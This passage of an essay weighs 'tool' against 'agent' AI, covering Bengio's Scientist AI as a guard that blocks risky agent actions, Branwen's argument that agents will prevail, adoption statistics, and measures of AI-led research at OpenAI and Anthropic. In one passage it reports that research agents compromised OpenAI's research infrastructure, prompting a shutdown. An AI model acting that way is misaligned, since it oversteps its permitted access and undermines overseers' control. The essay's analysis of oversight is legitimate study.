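Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a more radical restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world without acting on it or trying to please anyone. One part would generate theories that could account for the data. Another would answer questions by taking all of those theories into account, weighted by how probable each one is:

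P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose several guests fall ill after a wedding, and the data make it 70% likely that the chicken was to blame and 30% likely that it was the salad. A guest who ate only salad has perhaps a 2% chance of falling ill if the chicken was to blame, and a 50% chance if the salad was. The system would put the guest's overall chance at 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would answer 2%, and the guest might not bother to see a doctor.

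Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use such a system for research, and that it could also guard against agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. The hardest part may be generating the theories. If the cream was to blame but the system considered only the chicken and the salad, its answer would be wrong however carefully it weighted those two theories.

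Even an estimate can affect the world once people read it. Suppose a bank's customers all see the system's estimate of the chance that the bank will fail this month. If the estimate is 2%, they leave their money in and the bank survives. If it is 95%, they rush to withdraw it and the bank fails. Either estimate would look accurate afterwards, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should give. Developers could instead ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but they could rarely check the reply.

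### Does a system learn more by choosing for itself?

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that such restrictions won't last, because tools will be less intelligent and less valuable than agents. A system that learns to choose good actions can also learn to choose which data to study, which experiments to run, how long to think about a problem and when to consult an outside source. It should therefore become better even at answering questions.

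Being able to choose where to look can be a large advantage. For example, an underground cable might have 1,024 sections, one of which is broken, and a test at any joint shows which side the break is on. A technician who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch will find the break in ten tests. Another technician, whose tests are just as reliable but who has to test the joints in random order, will need about 680 on average.

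AI systems have benefited in the same way. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. In ARIA's invented worlds, models found unfamiliar laws by choosing their own experiments, and they would have been very unlikely to find those laws from text alone.

Pretraining is the best evidence against Branwen's claim about learning, because a language model picks up most of what it knows there without choosing what it reads. His claim looks stronger after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning and let models run programs and look things up. A system can apparently learn a great deal passively but gets more out of what it has learned once it can choose its own steps.

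However, these choices are of a very limited kind. The technician's rule for picking the next joint would fit in a few lines of code, and a program could follow it without caring whether the electricity came back on. Branwen gives good reasons to let a system decide how to look for an answer, but they don't show that it will answer better if it also decides which questions matter, let alone if it has goals of its own.

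A system that shows its users only answers may still take many actions to find them, which is a problem for the tool proposal. OpenAI's system received a question about fluids and returned a proof, as a tool would, but thousands of agents inside it were running programs and sending each other messages. Research agents also need somewhere to run their programs, and that can go wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) recounts that on 20 July 2026 the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

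### Do buyers want systems that act?

Branwen also claims that agents will win in the market, because a business that lets its system act will outdo one whose staff must carry out every recommendation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that companies are trying to make their models more like agents because that is what customers want.

*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (Axios, February 2025) reported that people collaborated with Claude in 57% of uses, while the model performed the task directly in the other 43%. Fortune (September 2025) reported that about 77% of businesses' prompts to Claude were for automation. These figures cover different groups of users, so they don't establish a trend, but they suggest that businesses were more willing than most people to hand over a task.

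Programmers have gone furthest in adopting coding agents. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. By contrast, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that only 20% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted coding agents, though 81% had tried chatbots for research. Programmers can usually run the result to see whether it works, but a social scientist may not learn that an agent chose an unsuitable statistical method until a reviewer points it out.

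People also seem to hold agents back less as they get used to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that in the longest sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests the models could already have handled more autonomy than people gave them.

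Companies have a strong financial reason to give AI agents more autonomy. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without that wait, an agent could in principle do up to five times as much work per session. The actual saving would be smaller, because an employee can run several agents at once and a waiting agent costs little. But managers who see the figure will still be tempted to require fewer approvals.

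Most of these numbers come from a company that sells agents, and its customers may not be typical. Even so, I think Branwen has largely been right about the market. But the customers are buying a system that chooses the steps toward a goal they set. A landlord with a leak wants a plumber who can find the cause and bring the right tools, but he doesn't want the plumber to decide what the flat should be used for.

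Restrictions on one system can also shift work to another. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. The next week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the chips. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

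### How much research do AI systems direct?

AI companies have an unusually strong reason to let their systems direct themselves, because automating AI research could help them build better systems sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a model.

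OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by research task, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. That fits OpenAI's description of the system as an intern, but the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. Abandoning a project can take one sentence, while writing its code takes thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did plenty of it.

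Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI system decided which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out the uncertain cases. The newest models may need less help, but for much of 2026 an agent often couldn't finish a day's work without someone stepping in.

Anthropic published its own measure that month in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would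 find a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none at AL5. The word "leads" overstates Claude's role, because the leader of a research group normally decides what the group will study, and at AL4 someone else has already decided that.

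*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. The second model could catch some of the first one's mistakes, but both might misjudge how much help Claude had received.

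Both companies were reporting on themselves, and an earlier case gives reason for caution. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company had framed the questions.

METR, an outside group, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Most of this came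 from people using AI as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls. Even if the estimate were true of some tasks, the company as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days, so the overall speed would only double. The 45 days that AI doesn't shorten might be spent waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

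Readers can't fully check METR's report either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had found that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

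### Steps, problems and ends

The laboratories' figures make more sense if we separate different kinds of self-direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, makes a similar division between carrying out a set task, designing an approach to a given goal, and deciding which problems are worth working on. Choosing ends is different from all three. Researchers could work on the same problem, such as making a model waste less electricity, whether their laboratory wanted to save money or reduce pollution.

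So far, AI systems have had to choose more of their own steps to become more capable. Agents that wait for instructions after every line of code can't do work that takes days, and nobody could have directed 10,000 agents through each stage of the Navier–Stokes proof. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude made more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, while the company's engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing.

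Surpassing people has not yet required AI systems to choose the main problem. People picked the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, and people still set the research priorities at OpenAI. But the line between choosing a problem and solving one isn't sharp. Proving a smaller result may be just a step for a mathematician who wants a theorem, but it is the whole problem for an agent assigned to prove that result. As people assign larger tasks, agents will have to choose more of the problems within them.

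The models may be getting better at such choices. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's June report, the best model's proposed next step in a research session beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. A good next step is still much easier to recognise than a good research programme, which may take years to show results. But if agents do the rest of the work ever faster, the time people spend choosing problems will account for more of the delay, and companies will have more to gain by letting agents choose the problems too.

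None of this evidence suggests that a system needs to choose its own goals to become more capable. An AI could be superhuman at picking research problems and still pick them to serve a purpose people gave it. It could even remain a tool, sending a research director a ranked list of a thousand problems and letting her decide. She would lose little control if she knew the field well enough to move the eleventh problem to the top. But if she approved the first ten every week because they had always turned out well, the system would in practice be choosing the problems.
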